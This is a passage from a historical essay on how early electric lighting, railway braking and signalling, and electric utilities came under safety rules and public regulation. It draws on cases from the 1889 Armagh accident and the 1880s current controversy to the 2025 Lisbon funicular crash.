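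In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, published in the November issue, Edison sorted the currents in use into four classes. He called steady direct current below two hundred volts harmless and high-voltage direct current dangerous. He said the uneven direct current of many arc-light machines could paralyse or kill at a touch, and alternating current at a thousand volts or more meant "instantaneous death". As evidence he cited nearly a hundred recorded deaths, a large dog he had seen die at 168 volts, and the French scientist d'Arsonval's finding that alternating current was more dangerous than direct current of the same average voltage.

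Edison thought that burying the wires would increase the danger, because no insulation lasted and high-voltage current would escape into neighbouring wires and travel along them into shops and houses. He compared it to putting a nitroglycerine factory underground to make it safe. He wanted the city to limit the voltage and send inspectors to enforce the limit, as it did with steam boilers. He suggested a limit of six or seven hundred volts for direct current. He wanted to prohibit alternating current altogether, and said that companies used it only to save money on copper and land.

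Edison publicly disclosed his connection with a competing company, telling readers that it owned patents for an alternating system and that he had opposed the purchase. But in private, in *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to Edison General Electric Co* of 30 October 1889, he recommended offering the public a system as close as possible to Westinghouse's. His company could then condemn Westinghouse's apparatus by condemning its own, which it had no intention of selling if it could avoid doing so. Thomas A. Edison Papers' *The Edison Electric Illuminating Co. of New York* records that the day before, his New York lighting company had invited the public to visit a station and test the force of its current for themselves.

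Westinghouse replied in the Review's next issue. Hughes reports that in a later article Westinghouse proposed his own safety rule, under which houses would receive only current that a transformer had separated from the street mains. He said this would reduce the risk of fire. It would also have excluded Edison's system, which had no transformers. A hostile parody of the first reply survives in the Edison archive, filed with Insull's *Telegram from Samuel Insull to Alfred Ord Tate*. It mocks Westinghouse for blaming direct current for the death of Feeks, the most famous victim, and for admitting that his street current was dangerous when he had said a year earlier that an ordinary person could stand a thousand volts. Brown had listed Feeks's death under alternating current.

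### Which warnings were correct

Brown and Edison were right that the overhead wires could kill people who had not been careless. In October 1889, city inspectors tested nine alternating-current circuits and found between 150 and 600 volts to earth on every one, although earlier tests had shown good insulation. These figures come from Brown, who had asked for the tests, but Hughes confirms that the chief inspector of the Health Department responded by recommending a ban on high voltage. People with the opposite interest were no more reliable. In 1888 the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body, had resolved that neither alternating nor direct current was dangerous.

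Edison was also right that alternating current is more dangerous than direct current at equal voltage. Later physiology supports him, since alternating current at mains frequencies disturbs the heart more easily and, as he said, can clamp a hand around a wire. But he was wrong to call death instantaneous and certain. In August 1890, when William Kemmler became the first prisoner New York executed by electricity, the first application of alternating current failed to kill him. Underestimating the danger could also be fatal. Franklin Pope, an engineer who had defended alternating current and worked for Westinghouse, died from it in an accident in 1895.

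Singling out alternating current was also misleading because a ban on it would have left other dangerous machines running. Jonnes describes New York's arc lights as running on alternating current, but both Brown and Edison wrote that many arc-light machines produced an uneven direct current. According to figures in the Auckland Star, this "pulsating" current caused sixty-two of the seventy-two deaths between 1880 and 1887. By 1890 Brown was publicly attributing thirty deaths to alternating current. Westinghouse's agents investigated and concluded that it could have caused only one of them. Neither side was neutral, and the true number probably lies between the two.

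Edison was mostly wrong about burying the wires. Exploding conduits gave his view some support at first, but better construction reduced the problem he described. *Letter from John Michels to New York Sun*, written in December 1889, describes London mains made of one copper tube inside another, with insulation around each and an iron pipe outside to stop pickaxes. Even Brown had said that burial would greatly reduce the risk, though not remove it.

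The proposed ban on alternating current looks worst in hindsight, since alternating current supplied more than 95 per cent of American electricity by 1917. Brown's less dramatic suggestions were much better. He wanted minimum standards of insulation, a limit on the number of lamps in a circuit, and a device to cut off the current automatically when a second connection to the ground appeared. Safety switches in modern homes do a similar job. Brown accepted that insulation would sometimes fail and wanted to stop the current when it did. Edison's call for inspectors was also sound, and he pointed out that in 1882 Britain had given a government board the power to make safety rules.

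### Fear in the home

By December 1889 people were afraid indoors as well. Harper's Weekly warned that a man ringing a doorbell "might be struck dead any instant", and Edison told the Tribune that a doorknob or a gas fixture could become deadly. The next month the New York World reported that frightened people were throwing out their telephones. Others hesitated to put a key in a lock, according to h2g2, and some owners cut the wires that crossed their roofs.

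Fear of telephones was more sensible than fear of front-door locks, because a telephone, unlike a lock, had a wire to the street, and a lighting current could in principle come in along it. Shells and Pebbles treats the destruction of telephones as irrational, which seems slightly unfair to people who had just read that Feeks died from touching what he took to be a telegraph wire.

For houses with electric light, the main question was whether the transformer could fail. In June 1888 Brown warned that only a thin layer of cotton or silk kept the street current out of the house, and that lightning or damp could break through it. Westinghouse wrote that December that the street current could "never, by any possibility," enter the house. The fault Brown described was real, and at least one manufacturer already had a remedy. Because of this risk, the inventor Elihu Thomson had advised against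 alternating current until he found a protective device for the transformer, and his company began selling alternating-current equipment in 1887.

There is little sign that many people died this way. The parody of Westinghouse mentions a customer's daughter, but it isn't evidence of a real death. None of the eighteen deaths on Brown's list for the summer and autumn of 1889 clearly happened in a home, and he had good reason to include any he knew of. The closest case is that of a fruit dealer in Pueblo, Colorado, who touched an electric lamp while standing on the pavement.

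According to a popular story, President Benjamin Harrison's family would not touch the light switches after the White House got electricity in 1891. The story comes from Ike Hoover, an electrician who worked on the installation and then joined the staff. He wrote that the family left the switches to him, and that the hall lamps burned all night until he came in the next morning to turn them off. His memoir appeared in 1934, more than forty years later, and he may have embellished the story. But he was there, so his account is much better evidence than the Bavarian medical report on railways.

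## How rails, brakes and signals made trains controllable

Tracks and brakes, the usual explanation for why people came to accept trains, do not explain why the first passengers got on. Trains had tracks from the start, yet early critics still worried that a fast train would get out of control. Brakes stayed weak for more than forty years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, and people travelled in huge numbers anyway. Better brakes may, however, explain why railways did not become intolerably dangerous as trains got faster and more frequent.

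The clearest statement from the period that brakes gave people control over trains comes from Adams's 1879 book on railroad accidents. In the chapter on brakes, reproduced as Catskill Archive's *The Battle of the Brakes*, Adams described a set of trials in England and wrote that the new brakes had "more than quadrupled the control over trains". He was talking about stopping distance, and he was arguing for equipment that most British carriages still lacked.

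Evidence about rails is more indirect and comes from how Parliament treated steam engines that ran without them. In July 1865 it passed a law on engines used "on Turnpike and other Roads for agricultural and other purposes", according to the title in Canal & River Trust's *An Act for further regulating the use of Locomotives*. Grace's Guide's *1865 Locomotive Act* gives the speed limits as four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each engine needed a crew of at least three. One of them had to walk at least sixty yards in front with a red flag, warn people with horses and signal to the driver, according to Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*. Anyone coming the other way with a horse could make the engine stop by raising a hand. Express trains at that time ran at about ten times the country limit, without anyone walking ahead.

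Lawmakers may have cared about the railways' fences as much as their rails, because the rules for road engines were largely about frightened horses. When Parliament relaxed the law for England in 1878, it dropped the flag, let the walker go as little as twenty yards ahead, and told him to help with any horses that needed it. The railway companies, by contrast, confined their engines to a fenced strip of their own land and kept other traffic off it.

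### Why rails make brakes more important

A railway wheel has a flange, a raised rim on its inner edge, which keeps it on the rail. If the driver sees a cow or another train on the line too late to stop, the train will hit it, because the driver cannot swerve as a road driver might. A train can change track only at points, where movable rails lead from one track to another, and a signalman usually chooses the route.

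Stopping is also harder on rails. Steel wheels roll easily on steel rails, which lets one engine pull a long train, but they grip poorly. If the brake blocks press too hard, the wheels lock and slide, which slows the train less than if they were still turning. *Railway Brakes*, an early engineering paper, describes experiments in which 2,000 pounds of friction was enough to make the wheels skid at 60 miles an hour. The friction also faded while the brakes were on, falling by 30 per cent in about ten seconds at constant speed and pressure. A very powerful brake on the engine alone was therefore little use, and engineers needed a moderate brake on every wheel of the train.

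A train that slows at a steady rate *a* from a speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/2*a*. From fifty miles an hour, or about 22.4 metres per second, a train would need about 1,000 metres to stop if it lost 0.25 metres per second of speed every second, and about 250 metres if it lost 1 metre per second every second. These two rates are only illustrations, but at any steady rate, doubling the speed quadruples the distance. At four miles an hour, a road engine would stop in between six and seven metres even at the lower rate. The 1865 Act kept road engines controllable by keeping them slow, but railways could not do the same because their business depended on speed.

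Measured results were close to the illustrations. In 1875 the Royal Commission on railway accidents tested eight kinds of brake near Newark, in the English Midlands. Each was fitted to a locomotive and thirteen carriages, and the trains made about seventy runs in six days. In the first runs, which used hand brakes alone, the trains took 1,120 yards (just over a kilometre) to stop from an average of 47 miles an hour, losing about 0.2 metres per second of speed every second. The best of the new brakes did so well that the Commission said every train should be able to stop from 50 miles an hour within 275 yards, almost exactly the 250 metres in the second illustration.

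Other sources give similar figures. An earlier chapter of Adams's book in the Catskill Archive says a train with hand brakes needed at least a minute and half a mile to stop from 45 miles an hour. In trials on the North Eastern Railway in 1877, trains with two of the newer brakes stopped from 50 miles an hour in about 200 metres on average. The crews in all these tests knew they were about to brake. A driver in ordinary service also had to notice the danger, and at 50 miles an hour the train travelled another 22 metres for every second the driver delayed.

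### Brakes that apply themselves

For the railways' first few decades, a driver who needed to stop the train whistled for the brakes, and men in different parts of the train each turned a handle to press blocks against the wheels of their own vehicle.

A continuous brake instead works on the whole train, and the driver can apply it from the engine. Inventors tried chains, liquids, steam, compressed air and vacuum. The most popular type in Britain in the 1870s was Smith's vacuum brake. The driver sucked air out of a pipe running under the carriages, and the pressure of the outside air pushed the brakes on. It was cheap and easy to understand. But if a coupling snapped and the pipe came apart, air rushed in and the carriages that had broken away had no continuous brake.

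George Westinghouse, who later sold alternating current, solved this problem. According to Railway Wonders of the World, he invented a compressed-air brake in 1869 and made it automatic in 1872. In the automatic brake, a pipe stays full of compressed air while the train is running, and each vehicle carries its own small tank of air. The driver brakes by letting air out of the pipe. When the pressure in the pipe falls, a valve lets air from the tank push the brakes on. The brake is fail-safe because a broken pipe also lets air out, so if a train comes apart, both halves brake without anyone having to act.

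Henry Tyler, a former chief government railway inspector, pointed out another advantage. A driver could not start the train properly with a leaking pipe, so he would learn of the fault in the station. A fault in a simple vacuum brake could go unnoticed until an emergency. Adams thought the reliability of the simpler brakes made them dangerous, because crews learned to trust them. He predicted in 1879 that companies would keep using them until "some not-to-be forgotten catastrophe of the first magnitude".

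The Westinghouse automatic clearly won at Newark, but the companies were slow to buy it. In August 1877 the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railways, sent them five requirements for a good brake, including that it should apply itself in an accident. The Board also hinted that Parliament would step in if the companies did nothing. Adams reports that only about a fifth of British carriages had continuous brakes of any kind at the end of 1878. Companies chose different systems, so when carriages from two lines ran in one train, the crew often had to go back to hand brakes.

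The London and North Western, the most important company in the country, openly refused to fit automatic brakes. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, quotes the company's chairman as telling a shareholders' meeting that the directors "set their faces against self-acting brakes" and that he did not believe any man in his senses would want them to risk their trains with one. The worry was reasonable, since automatic brakes were complicated and sometimes stopped a train for no good reason. But the company's locomotive superintendent was part inventor and owner of the rival brake it was fitting, and by June 1879 it had put that brake on 2,052 carriages.

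Supporters of automatic brakes had interests too. Tyler gave a paper recommending the brakes while he was deciding whether to accept a post with Westinghouse's company. He told the audience about the offer, and one engineer present called the paper "an elaborate puff". As with electrical currents a decade later, some of the people who knew the danger best had something to sell. With brakes, though, the Newark trials gave Parliament measurements to judge by, and Tyler had praised continuous brakes in an accident report before Westinghouse made his offer.

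### Keeping trains apart

On early lines, staff kept trains apart by time, letting each one leave a set number of minutes after the one before. This worked as long as the first train kept moving. If it broke down round a bend, the next driver might not see it until he was a few hundred yards away, when he needed half a mile to stop.

Block signalling separates trains by distance. The railway company divides its line into sections and puts a signalman at each boundary. He may let a train into a section only after the signalman at the far end has telegraphed that the previous train has left. The telegraph pioneer William Fothergill Cooke proposed this in 1842, and the line between Norwich and Yarmouth used a version of it from 1844. A signal placed far enough before the danger gives the driver room to brake, so he no longer has to see the train in front. Block signals and better brakes depend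 on each other, because a signal helps only if the driver can stop at it.

Rails take a train wherever the points send it, including into another train, so confining a train to rails is safe only if the points are set correctly. Without interlocking, a tired signalman could set the points for a siding and give the main-line train a clear signal, or clear two trains onto the same piece of track. John Saxby patented an early form of interlocking in 1856. Metal bars connect the levers in the signal box so that one lever physically blocks another. The signalman cannot clear a signal until the points are set to match it, and he cannot move the points once he has cleared it.

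The block system and interlocking make some common mistakes impossible and others much less likely to end in a collision, but both still depend on careful people. A signalman who wrongly believes a section is empty can defeat the block system, and interlocking does nothing about a driver who misses a signal.

### The Armagh accident

The catastrophe that Adams had predicted came ten years later. On 12 June 1889 a long excursion train full of Sunday school children and adults left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, for Warrenpoint on the coast. Major-General C. S. Hutchinson investigated for the Board of Trade, and *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (Sinton Family Trees, 2002) transcribes his report.

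The driver, Thomas McGrath, had expected thirteen vehicles and found fifteen. He objected, and by his own account the station-master replied that other drivers did not grumble about taking an excursion. McGrath could have had help from the engine of the next train, but decided he could manage without it. His engine stalled about two hundred yards short of the top of a climb of more than three miles. An ordinary passenger train was due to leave Armagh behind it. The company used staffs and tickets on that line rather than block signalling. These prevented trains from meeting head-on but let one follow another after an interval.

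A company clerk named Elliott was in charge of the excursion. To save time, he decided to take the first five vehicles on to the next station and come back for the other ten. The train's continuous vacuum brake was not automatic, so it stopped working on the rear vehicles as soon as a porter uncoupled the pipes. Only one hand brake in the last carriage and some stones behind the wheels then held the ten loaded carriages on a slope of 1 in 75.

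To start, McGrath let his engine roll back about a foot, and the front half of the train bumped the rear half. The rear carriages crushed the stones and began to move. Elliott put down more stones, while the guard and two passengers tried to tighten the hand brake. The porter ran after the carriages to couple them up again, but fell. After a mile and a half, the runaway carriages were going about forty miles an hour. They hit the ordinary train, whose driver had seen them coming and slowed to about five.

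By 8 July, when Hutchinson signed the report, 78 passengers had died, 22 of them fifteen or younger, and another 260 had been injured. Staff had locked many carriage doors on both sides so that children could not open them during the journey. Hutchinson thought this had probably kept some passengers from getting out while the carriages were still moving slowly.

Hutchinson then had a similar train put together and repeated the manoeuvre on the same hill. This time the hand brake held all ten vehicles, even when the engine bumped them. He concluded that the guard had not applied the brake fully, or that a passenger in the guard's compartment had moved the handle after the guard got out to place stones. The same engine, with an experienced driver, pulled a train of about the same weight as the original to the top at a steady fifteen miles an hour. Hutchinson blamed Elliott most, for dividing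 the train at all and for calling the guard away from his brake.

So the crew could have prevented the disaster with the equipment they had. But Hutchinson also wrote that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented it whatever they did. When the porter disconnected the brake pipes, the brake would have gone on, or stayed on, in all ten vehicles, and no bump from the engine could have moved them. He made a weaker claim for block signalling. The carriages would still have run away, but the other train would have been standing at Armagh instead of climbing towards them, and the crash would have been much less violent. The carriages would have lost some speed on the gentler slope and the level track near the station, and a signalman with his points set properly could have diverted them into a goods yard.

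According to The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster*, six officials faced charges and none was convicted. Elliott's first jury could not agree on a verdict, and a second jury acquitted him.

### Inspectors without power, and then a law

Britain had had railway inspectors for almost fifty years by then. The 1840 law behind them, reproduced in vLex's *Railway Regulation Act 1840*, begins with the statement that public safety requires the "due Supervision of Railways". Companies had to give a month's notice before opening a line so that Board of Trade inspectors could examine it, and from 1842 the Board could postpone the opening if it thought the line unsafe. Once trains were running, the inspectors had much less power. They investigated accidents and published their findings, but could not make a company act on them. This is why the Newry and Armagh line in Hutchinson's report had no block signalling,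 although the Board had insisted on it for new lines for years. The line had opened in 1864, before that rule, and nobody could make its owners add it.

After Armagh, MPs asked why so much advice had had so little effect. Six days after the accident, one MP said in a question recorded in Hansard that inspectors had recommended automatic brakes in their reports on many hundreds of accidents since 1877. In Hansard's *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company*, the MP Channing asked whether Hutchinson had told the same company eleven years earlier that an automatic brake would have prevented a similar collision. According to Hansard, another MP put it to the government that the company worked only 23 of its 518 miles of line on the block system. The questioners were critics who had picked the worst facts they could find, but the company's record at Armagh was consistent with those facts.

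The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August, eleven weeks after the accident. It gave the Board of Trade a new power to order companies to adopt block signalling and interlocking on passenger lines, and to fit automatic continuous brakes to passenger trains. Its five conditions for a brake were nearly the same as those officials had set out in the circular of 1877, so Parliament did not have to work out what a safe brake was. The Act also made the changes easier to pay for by letting companies borrow the cost at up to five per cent interest.

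The law had limits. The Board had to hear each company before giving an order, and it could allow exceptions. In March 1890, according to Hansard, its president was still deciding what to order one company to do. The brake rule also left out goods trains, many of which ran without continuous brakes well into the twentieth century.

By 1889 the block system had been in use for 45 years, interlocking had been around for 33, and Westinghouse's automatic brake for 17. Some companies had adopted all three voluntarily, but nobody was required to install any of them on the line that the Armagh passengers were using. Public regulation made safety devices available to people who lived on the lines of companies that had not adopted them voluntarily.

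### The American law and railway workers' deaths

In the United States the main concern was for railway workers. American freight trains still relied on brakemen, who walked along the roofs of moving cars to turn the hand brakes. Other men stood between the cars to couple them. Westinghouse adapted his brake for long freight trains in about 1887. In 1873 Eli Janney had patented a coupler that closed automatically when two cars met, but the railroads did not agree on his type as the standard until the late 1880s.

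On 2 March 1893, the U.S. Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, which became known as the Safety Appliance Act. It made automatic couplers and power brakes compulsory on interstate lines from the beginning of 1898. Every train had to include enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without help from brakemen. Each violation carried a penalty of $100. Railroads could also no longer argue in court that a worker injured by illegal equipment had accepted the risk merely by staying in the job. Federal regulators could extend the deadline, and they did so after a financial panic in 1893. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022), the new deadline was 1900.

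Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* gives death rates for the men who worked on trains. Its figures for braking deaths cover falls from cars and collisions with bridges and other overhead objects.

| Deaths per 1,000 workers a year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American trainmen, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| American trainmen, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
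| American trainmen, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| British trainmen, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| British trainmen, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Deaths from the two dangers that the Act addressed fell in twelve years, by 55 per cent for coupling and 38 per cent for braking. It is less clear how much of this the law achieved. More than half of the fall in coupling deaths had already happened by 1895, three years before the first deadline. Aldrich says that railroads began to fit the new equipment after 1888 because it raised productivity as well as safety, and that the law gave the process "a boost".

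The total death rate fell much less than the rate from coupling and braking. The American rate from other causes rose from about 3.5 deaths per thousand in 1889 to about 4.5 in 1901, which offset almost half of the gain. Traffic may partly explain the rise, since it was light in 1895 and had recovered by 1901. The British rate for all causes fell by almost half over the same years, but fewer coupling deaths account for only a small part of that, and the figures do not show how much was due to the 1889 Act. In 1901, about one American trainman in 136 still died at work, a danger that passenger safety figures did not reflect.

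### Tracks, brakes and the Lisbon funicular

On 3 September 2025 a car on Lisbon's Glória funicular, a street railway on a steep hill, ran away and crashed even though its driver applied both sets of brakes. The accident killed 16 people, including the driver, and injured 24, according to Diário de Notícias' *O ponto da situação um ano após o descarrilamento*.

The main facts come from the *Nota Informativa* (2025) that GPIAAF, Portugal's office for investigating air and rail accidents, published three days later. Two cars of about 14 tonnes each hung from the ends of one cable, which ran round a large wheel at the top of the hill. As one car went down, its weight helped pull the other up, so the electric motors had to supply only the remaining force. The main brake used compressed air to press shoes against steel strips in a slot between the rails. A hand brake acted on the wheels.

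The designers had planned for a broken cable, and in theory their system was as fail-safe as Westinghouse's. If the cable went slack, a mechanism in each car was supposed to apply the air brake at full force. A separate device at the top of the hill would cut the power, which would also apply the brakes.

About six metres into the journey, the cable came loose from its fixing inside the upper car. The lower car rolled back about ten metres and stopped at the end of its track. The upper car gathered speed downhill. Its driver immediately applied the air brake and then the hand brake, without effect. After about 170 metres the car left the rails at a bend and hit a building at about 60 kilometres an hour. This all took less than fifty seconds.

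GPIAAF found that the power had cut out as intended, which should have applied the air brakes automatically. It had not yet been able to check the other mechanism. But the brakes were evidently on, because the driver had applied them. They were meant to stop the car if the cable failed, but they were too weak to stop a moving car unless the cable still connected it to the other car, whose weight balanced it.

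On a slope of 18 per cent, the average on that street, gravity speeds up a free car by about 1.7 metres per second every second. A brake that just met the standard set after the Newark trials, a deceleration of about 1 metre per second every second on level track, could not have held the car still. On the gentler hill at Armagh, gravity's pull was only about 0.13 metres per second every second. If the speed estimate for Lisbon is right, the car accelerated at about 0.8 metres per second every second, so the brakes and other friction offset roughly half of gravity's pull. GPIAAF warned that its speed estimate was uncertain.

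A routine inspection that same morning found nothing wrong, but workers could not see the part of the cable that failed without taking the fixing apart. The preliminary report that October said that the cable was unsuitable and had no certification for carrying passengers (BBC, *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings*). An audit a year later confirmed that it was unsuitable and found the same problem on other historic funiculars in the city (Observador, *Relatórios de auditoria após acidente no elevador da Glória*, 2026). The investigators expect to publish their final report near the end of March 2027, after tests of the cable, the brakes and their grip on the rails (Sol, *Relatório final sobre acidente do ascensor da Glória*, 2026). Details of the explanation could still change, particularly why the brakes were so weak.

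Public regulation was also missing. In the first days GPIAAF could not establish which public body, if any, was responsible for overseeing the funicular's safety, although it was not the national transport regulator. An accredited firm inspected the cars during major overhauls every four years, but only because Carris, the operator, chose to request it. According to RTP's *GPIAAF formalizou recomendações de segurança aceites por Carris e IMT*, GPIAAF has since told Carris not to reopen its funiculars until independent specialists have reassessed the cable fixings and the brakes. It has also asked for rules that would put every funicular in the country under technical supervision.

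## How electricity became a regulated utility

Electricity became a regulated utility through two largely separate efforts. Engineers and insurers made current safe enough to use at home, and lawmakers made the companies that sold it answer to the public for their prices and service. Either effort could have succeeded without the other.

### Making the current safe

After the panic of 1889, New York relied on insulating and burying electric wires to confine the current. Neither method is perfect, so other devices stop the current when confinement fails.

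The simplest safety device is the fuse, a short piece of metal that carries all the current in a circuit. Current heats metal, and the heat rises with the square of the current, so twice the current produces four times the heat. If two bare wires touch and the current jumps, the fuse melts and breaks the circuit before the wires in the wall get hot enough to start a fire. A circuit breaker does the same job with a switch that somebody can reset afterwards. A fuse is fail-safe, much like Westinghouse's automatic brake, because the fault triggers the protection. But a householder can defeat the fuse by replacing it with a thicker piece of metal.

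Fuses protect buildings better than they protect people. Suppose a 230-volt live wire comes loose inside a washing machine and touches the metal case. Nothing happens until somebody with damp hands touches the machine. If that person's body has a resistance of 2,000 ohms, the current through it is 230/2,000, or a little over a tenth of an ampere. That can stop a heart, but it is far too little to melt a 13-ampere fuse.

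Earthing deals with this by connecting the case to the ground through a thick wire. If the fault path has a total resistance of one ohm, 230 amperes flow as soon as the loose wire touches the case, and the fuse melts almost immediately, probably before anyone has touched the machine. Many homes now also have a switch that compares the current going out with the current coming back. A difference of about 0.03 amperes means some current is escaping, perhaps through a person, and the switch cuts the supply in a fraction of a second. Unlike a fuse, this switch can jam, so it has a test button.

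### Insurers, laboratories and Parliament

In the United States, fire insurers were among the first to make people install electrical safety equipment. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters published wiring rules in 1881, the year before the Pearl Street power station opened. According to *The ‘Old AI’*, insurers charged less when a building followed the rules and used approved products. One of the essay's two authors thinks it more likely than not that it contains an important error, but this part makes sense because insurers have to pay for fires, which gives them a reason to care about wiring even if officials don't.

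In 1894 the engineer William Merrill opened a testing laboratory in Chicago with insurers' backing. The laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories, tested wires, sockets, switches and bulbs, and published a list of approved devices in 1898. The National Electrical Code of 1897 replaced several competing sets of rules with one that engineers and insurers had agreed on. The code was compulsory only where a city or state adopted it as law. Elsewhere, an owner who ignored it risked paying more for insurance.

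Fire insurers lost nothing when a lineman such as John Feeks died on a pole, so they had much less reason to worry about the people in the greatest danger.

British law gave officials a larger role. Under the Electric Lighting Act of 1882, the Board of Trade, which also inspected railways, could authorise a company to supply electricity and attach safety rules to the permission. The Act also entitled customers in the same area to supply on the same terms, and allowed the local authority to buy the company out after 21 years. Little construction followed. Promoters blamed the purchase clause, and in 1888 Parliament extended the period to 42 years.

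*A Mighty Cobweb* (Kay, 2020) describes the evidence that a committee of MPs heard in 1885 about overhead telephone and telegraph wires. A surveyor from Manchester said that two or three thousand wires crossed one street there, and that he had seen one snap and coil up in a way that could have caught somebody by the neck. Sir George Campbell, an MP, could not find out who owned the wire over his own house. He considered cutting it down with an axe but was afraid of killing a child. Newcastle had hardly any overhead wires because its council had insisted from the start that wires be buried, and a telephone company complained that the rule was stifling its business.

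The committee concluded that people had greatly exaggerated the danger. It thought companies should have the right to run wires over private property unless the occupier successfully appealed to the local authority. The committee was probably right about the danger from telephone and telegraph wires alone, which could hurt people mainly by falling on them. But Feeks's death four years later showed that the finding did not hold where high-voltage lines shared the street. Newcastle's council had wanted to avoid the tangle of wires it saw in other cities, but its rule also gave some protection against this danger, which the committee had not been asked to judge.

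### Grain elevators and the public interest

Safe wiring did not limit what customers paid for electricity. To control prices, American lawmakers used a legal idea that courts had already applied to other businesses. In the 1870s Illinois set a maximum charge for storing grain in Chicago's large warehouses, known as elevators. An elevator owner named Munn argued that the state was depriving him of property without due process of law. The judges ruled against him on 1 March 1877, by seven votes to two, according to a case summary from Oxford University Press.

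In *Munn v. Illinois*, Chief Justice Morrison Waite of the U.S. Supreme Court drew on Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English jurist who had written that property "affected with a public interest" was no longer purely private. Hale's example, according to the legal encyclopedia entry *Affected With a Public Interest*, was a wharf with a crane, whose owner had to keep his charges reasonable once he had opened it to the public. Waite wrote that such an owner "must submit to be controlled by the public for the common good". The legal database OpenJurist marks this as the sentence later courts relied on most.

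Waite soon applied the same reasoning to railroads. Almost every business interests the public in some way, so the reasoning needed a clearer limit. A year after the decision, Justice Joseph Bradley provided one by tying the idea to monopoly. A farmer with only one place to store his grain, for example, cannot avoid a high price by going elsewhere. Later rulings weakened the precedent, but it gave states a legal basis for regulating electric companies, which hardly existed when Waite wrote.

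### Why one set of wires can be cheaper than two

The argument about monopoly fitted electricity unusually well because of the cost of the wires. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 homes, a company borrows $10 million at 8 per cent to wire all the streets, so it pays $800,000 a year in interest. Generating power costs another $40 a year for each home.

If one company serves the whole town, interest comes to $80 per home and the total cost is $120. If two companies each wire every street and split the customers equally, interest comes to $160 per home and the total is $200. The second set of wires adds $800,000 a year to the town's costs and provides no extra electricity. Economists call this kind of business a natural monopoly, because one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more.

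But the single company has no reason to charge only $120. It could charge $190, and a rival that expected to win half the town would still lose money by wiring the streets again. So the cheapest arrangement also leaves customers most exposed to high prices, unless somebody outside the company limits what it charges.

The argument is strongest for the wires. In many countries, several companies now generate power and send it along the same network.

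### Insull's bargain

On 7 June 1898 Samuel Insull, head of the Chicago Edison Company and formerly Edison's private secretary, asked his own industry to accept price control. He was speaking as president of its trade body, the National Electric Light Association. *The Insull Speech of 1898* (Bradley, 2010) reprints the speech.

Insull told the members that competition eventually raised prices, because it frightened investors, which made borrowing more expensive, and because competitors always merged and passed on the cost of their duplicated equipment. He wanted each company to have an exclusive territory and, in return, to have its prices set by public bodies at "cost plus a reasonable profit". He expected the security of this arrangement to lower interest charges, which he called by far the largest part of the cost. In the imaginary town, a company that could borrow at 5 per cent instead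 of 8 would have costs of $90 per home instead of $120.

Insull did not say which public bodies should do this, and he even spoke of preserving municipal control. Bradley, a free-market critic of the system, says Insull preferred state regulation to city politics. Bradley also reports that most other heads of electric companies opposed the plan at first.

In 1907 Wisconsin and New York became the first states with strong utility commissions, according to the Badger Institute's *Critical Issues in the Regulation of Electric Utilities in Wisconsin*. The economist John Commons drafted Wisconsin's law at the request of Progressive legislators. The Wisconsin Court System's *Articles on Wisconsin legal history* explains that the law limited companies to "reasonable" rates and gave the state's railroad commission the power to enforce them. The legislature feared that companies would challenge the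 law as a taking of their property, so it let them choose whether to come under it. A company that did so received an open-ended permit, and competitors could then enter its territory only if the commission found that the public needed them. This was close to what Insull had proposed.

Other states followed quickly. *Regulations of Urban Utilities in Iowa* (1912) compared the laws of seventeen states, and *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*, a post on an economics blog, reports that almost all states regulated electric companies by about 1920. These companies were now public utilities, businesses that supply an essential service, usually as local monopolies, with a duty to serve and public oversight of their prices.

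### Who the bargain protected

Economists disagree about why so many states accepted regulation. In *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, Giberson describes the mainstream view that electric companies were natural monopolies and that states regulated their rates to protect customers. On the opposing view, the companies wanted regulation because it kept out competitors. The companies also had reason to fear city governments. Insull spent much of his speech attacking the idea that cities should own and run electric plants, and a state commission was a way to prevent that.

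Insull's position in Chicago fits either account. According to Brewminate's *Powering a Generation*, by 1907 he had bought twenty other utility companies and had a virtual monopoly in the city, so he had a great deal to protect. But his company ran large, efficient steam turbines, and its electricity was among the cheapest in the world. He could have sincerely believed that monopoly helped customers while knowing that he also benefited from it.

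States with lower electricity rates tended to adopt regulation earlier, and their rates then fell more slowly than rates elsewhere. This looks like protection for the companies, because if states had been trying to rescue customers, those with the highest rates would probably have acted first. But there is another possible explanation. Before state commissions, companies depended on franchises, or permits, from city governments, many of which were corrupt. A company that had already paid for its power station and wires could not take them away if politicians demanded bribes or lower prices. Investors may therefore have been reluctant to pay for new equipment until a state commission offered more stability, and customers may have had to accept slower price cuts for the equipment to be built.

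New York offers better evidence than Wisconsin's permits that regulation was meant to protect the public. Charles Evans Hughes, the governor who pushed for New York's commission, had become known partly for investigating what New Yorkers paid for gas. Reformers and companies probably supported the same laws for different reasons.

The bargain had weaknesses, whoever it was meant to benefit. A commission that sets prices from costs relies on the company's own books to know what those costs are. A company that can pass its costs on to customers also has less reason to reduce them. And a state commission's authority stopped at the state border. Insull later built a pyramid of holding companies across many states, which collapsed in the early 1930s, and Congress responded in 1935 with a law regulating utility holding companies.

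Britain developed a different system. Electricity supply remained local and uncoordinated until 1926, when Parliament created a public corporation to build a national grid. The state took over the rest of the industry in 1948 and began selling it in 1990, but kept a regulator. Public regulation of electricity has therefore taken quite different forms, and countries have changed them when they stopped working well.

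### Keeping supply and demand equal

A commission can set a fair price once a year, but the operators of an electric grid must match generation to what customers are using at every moment, because wires store almost no energy.

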